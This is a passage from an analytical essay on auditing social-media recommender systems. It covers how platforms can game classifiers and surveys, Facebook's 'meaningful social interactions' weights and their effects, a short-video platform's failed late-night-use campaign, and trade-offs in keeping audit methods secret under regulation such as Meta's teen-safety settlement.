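The classifier is the easier measure to game. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a feed are hostile and the classifier catches 8 of them. If the platform removes those 8 and fills the gaps with harmless posts, only 2 hostile posts remain. But if it fills the gaps by predicted engagement, it may choose 8 hostile posts that the classifier misses, because those draw the same angry replies, and the feed would again contain 10. The classifier would find no hostile posts in either case, so the auditor needs people to label a fresh sample of the posts it passed.

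A platform can raise its survey results by showing a user's favourite kind of video just before the question, or by asking ten minutes into a session instead of at one in the morning. It can also raise them by changing who answers. Suppose 70 per cent of light users and 40 per cent of heavy users are satisfied, and a fifth of all users are heavy. A random sample would put satisfaction at 64 per cent. If heavy users supply only a tenth of the answers, the figure rises to 67 per cent. The platform may have an innocent reason for asking heavy users less often, such as not wanting to pester the people who open the app most.

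As in a holdout, the score can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 of the others quit, the satisfied share rises from 70 to 78 per cent although nobody is better off. If abuse drives the cyclists off the platform, the classifier finds fewer quarrels. Surveying people who have left costs more, because they no longer see surveys in the app.

Users can also coordinate to move a score. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The cross-group score described earlier is the lower of two groups' approval rates. A joke about cyclists scores 5 if 5 of the town's 100 cyclists approve of it. If 60 drivers follow enough cycling accounts for the platform to class them as cyclists,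 and all 60 approve of the joke, the cyclists' approval rate becomes 65 out of 160 and the score rises to 41.

An auditor shouldn't treat every campaign to boost an item as fraud. Fedorova and colleagues model readers with mainstream tastes who deliberately boost a niche item so that the system recommends it to the minority who would love it. Under certain conditions, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform's engagement also rises, partly because the model counts the deliberate boosts as engagement.

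### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook built a measure meant to serve users' welfare into its ranker. Mark Zuckerberg announced that January that product managers would aim to help people interact more with friends and family rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that the feed would favour posts that people might want to discuss with their friends and would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Fortune (2018) reported that by the end of the month, time spent had dropped by roughly 5 per cent.

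Much of what outsiders know about what happened inside Facebook during this change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied and gave to federal law enforcement, according to CBS News. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses leaked documents to describe a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

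The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to a reconstruction by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ranker used the points as the weights in its value model and adjusted the score for how close the viewer was to the poster. The same points therefore ordered the feed and measured whether the new ordering had succeeded.

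A comment could earn 30 points whether it was an insult or a condolence. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the post earned as many points before multipliers as 545,000 to 870,000 likes would have, depending on how many of the shares included text.

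BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of that year, so he had an interest in changing the ranking. But Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the ranking's heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and they found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshared posts.

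Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because the parties were pursuing reach while Facebook had wanted to encourage conversation.

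The company's measures soon gave conflicting results. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

Facebook partly fixed this in spring 2020. For civic and health posts, it reduced a boost for content that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was thus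 willing to reject a remedy for MSI's side effects to protect the metric, which Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being.

Narayanan describes two further attempts. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. He suspects that this helped posts designed to provoke comments, but acknowledges that nobody outside the company can be sure. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys to train a model that identified posts as good or bad for the world. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. A company can thus remove much of a survey-based score's effect without anyone tampering with the survey.

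Facebook disputed the interpretation of the documents more than their contents. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and ascribing false motives to the company. He did not dispute the weights, but argued that some of the fixes researchers propose have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, told Hagey and Horwitz that people exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

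In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but staff had complained in memos, more narrowly, that the ranking rewarded outrage. According to Gizmodo, Haugen's lawyers also complained to the US securities regulator that Zuckerberg had misled investors when he announced the change.

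| Part of the account | Basis |
|---|---|
| Aim of improving well-being; priority for friends and family | Public statements by Zuckerberg and Mosseri |
| Fall of about 5% in time spent | Company executives, in public |
| Motive of reversing the decline in comments | Leaked memos and training videos |
| Weights of 1, 5 and 30; later cut to 1.5 for reshares | Leaked documents |
| Users' lower opinion of their feeds | Leaked summaries of surveys |
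| Publishers and parties turning to outrage | Leaked email and internal reports, supported by an outside researcher's interview |
| Zuckerberg's condition for a wider fix | A leaked memo by Stepanov, who was recounting a meeting |
| Less weight on comments and shares for political posts from 2021 | Facebook's announcement and Backstrom's interview |

The leaked documents are good evidence of the weights and of what employees believed, but weaker evidence of how much the change altered public debate. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise. They report no measurement of users' well-being, although improving it was the stated aim of the change.

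### A campaign against late-night use

A ranker's learning can defeat an attempt to improve welfare even when nobody games the measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the ranker added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

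Users typically get about 400 recommendations a day, so the campaign directly changed at most 0.25 per cent of a user's videos, and only on the day the reminder appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 per cent of the treated group got a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. The treated group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 per cent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use stayed up by about 1 per cent for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks. An auditor who counted only the reminders delivered would have missed these increases and judged the campaign a success.

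These increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers treated each person's eight days as separate observations, which makes the standard errors too small, by a factor of 2.8 at most. Both increases would remain significant after correcting for this.

The size of the effects is more surprising. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93 per cent among people who got a reminder only because of the bonus, which is hard to attribute to one video of under half a minute. They think the ranker had underestimated many users' interest in celebrities. When users responded to the reminders, the ranker adjusted their later feeds. Games, anime and sports gained share, while books and news lost it. The shifts tracked how common each category had been in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Livestreams, which the feed's ranker does not select, gained no viewing time.

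The researchers could not observe the ranker's updates directly, and they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more. Their explanation also doesn't easily explain why, over the next eight weeks, the share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9 per cent while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent. They did not measure sleep or well-being, so the experiment shows that the campaign failed to reduce late-night use but does not show that it left people worse off.

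An auditor should therefore measure the behaviour that a safety feature is meant to change, and keep measuring it after the platform switches the feature off. A platform could also try keeping responses to safety messages out of the ranker's training data, though this experiment did not test that.

### Safeguards and their costs

Using several measures with different weaknesses makes an audit harder to game. A platform can raise reported satisfaction by timing its surveys cleverly, but that won't make people sleep longer or cyclists feel safer. More measures cost more, however, and raise the risk of a false alarm. Averaging them reduces this risk but lets the platform offset lost sleep with higher satisfaction, so the auditor has to decide in advance how to combine them.

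Auditors can also rotate the survey questions or keep them secret, so that a platform can't tune its feed to one wording. But changing the questions makes it harder to compare one year with the next. If satisfaction rises from 64 to 67 per cent in the year the wording changes, nobody can tell whether users are happier or the new question is easier to agree with. Auditors could separate the two by asking a random half of the sample each version for a year, but each version would then get half as many answers. The change in wording matters much less in a randomised trial, because both groups get the same question. Questions also don't stay secret for long once thousands of people have seen them on their phones.

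An independent body can survey users without any data from the platform. Moehring and colleagues note that regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already do this regularly, and they suggest using such surveys to check the figures companies publish. If satisfaction rises by 8 points in the company's survey but stays flat in the independent one, the auditor has reason to look at how the company chose its sample. But if the independent survey includes 400 of a platform's users each year, its margin of error on a year-to-year change is about 6 points, so the survey would miss subtler gaming. It also can't separate the ranker's effect from other influences on users.

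Even an ungamed measure needs periodic checks against the long-term outcome it stands for. By surveying about 2,000 people in each period, an auditor could reliably detect a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 in the correlation between satisfaction and well-being a year later. This check is fairly cheap but insufficient, because the correlation may hold among users even after the platform has found ways to raise satisfaction without improving well-being. Similarly, Facebook's extra comments may have lacked the benefits of conversations between friends. Detecting this problem requires long randomised trials.

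The metrics a company uses to judge its product teams can show what those teams are likely to do with a welfare score. Moehring and colleagues explain that technology companies often give each team an objective and a few measurable "key results", and may tie pay to them. The researchers want platforms to publish these targets rather than every metric they track, because the few metrics that determine whether a change launches would be hard to find among thousands. They would consider it cause for alarm if a team's targets covered only engagement year after year.

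Auditors can also learn from which metrics a company lacks. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in the American states' 2026 trial against the company that its product design focused on how often and how long people used the apps, PBS reported. He also said there were "no goals, no metrics" for finding users under 13, according to Fortune (2026). Béjar is a critic of Meta, but an auditor could check his testimony against the teams' written targets.

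Publishing team metrics can expose plans for products that haven't launched, so Moehring and colleagues would allow some confidential exceptions. They also warn that a company could easily judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another. An auditor would therefore have to compare the published targets with staff reviews, bonuses and launch decisions. A memo like Stepanov's would reveal more than any published list, because it records which metric took priority when two conflicted. Disclosure rules may also fail in US courts. A federal appeals court found that a California law requiring platforms to disclose some moderation policies probably violated the First Amendment.

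### How much the platform should know

The European Commission keeps its TikTok test methods secret to prevent gaming. But a company facing a large fine has a strong claim to know the standard it must meet. Without knowing the standard, engineers can't test a new ranking against it before launch, and the company can't show that the regulator's test is faulty if, for example, its classifier labels a dialect as abuse.

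Public standards can also encourage improvement. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of car safety, where standardised tests let American buyers compare models and pushed manufacturers to innovate. Social media has no similar standard. The comparison is limited, though, because a platform can improve its survey results by choosing when to ask, while a manufacturer generally has to build a stronger car to do better in a crash test.

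Meta's settlement with American states shows how a precise public rule can leave room for gaming. A federal judge approved the deal on 26 August, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). It sets a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day across Meta's apps, but *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (China Daily, 2026) reports that messaging and long-form video don't count. If Meta steered teenagers from short videos to long ones, their total time could rise while the audited figure stayed within the limit. An auditor should therefore track the uncounted time as well.

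The settlement's auditor should be able to do so. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems and staff, except for legally privileged material, with reports going to a committee of state attorneys general and summaries to the public. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, found that whistleblowers considered the auditor key to the deal, though nobody thought the arrangement perfect. Meta and the states choose the auditor together, and Meta pays for the ten years of monitoring, so it may be hard to keep test methods secret from the company for that long. The deal also creates a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. If the foundation is independent enough, it could hold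 the confidential questions instead.

As a workable compromise, the regulator would publish what it is measuring, the pass mark, the sampling rules and the method of analysis, but hold back the exact questions, the test accounts and the dates until the audit was over. For a classifier, it could give the platform one set of labelled posts for checking errors and keep another for the test. Moehring and colleagues propose a similar compromise for ranking weights, with platforms disclosing only which quarter of the range each weight falls into. This protects trade secrets but can hide important changes. For instance, X's cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 could have left it in the same quarter.

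If a platform fails the audit, it should get the questions, the data and the analysis before any penalty becomes final, so it can contest the result. The regulator would then have to replace those questions, and should budget for writing and validating new ones each year.
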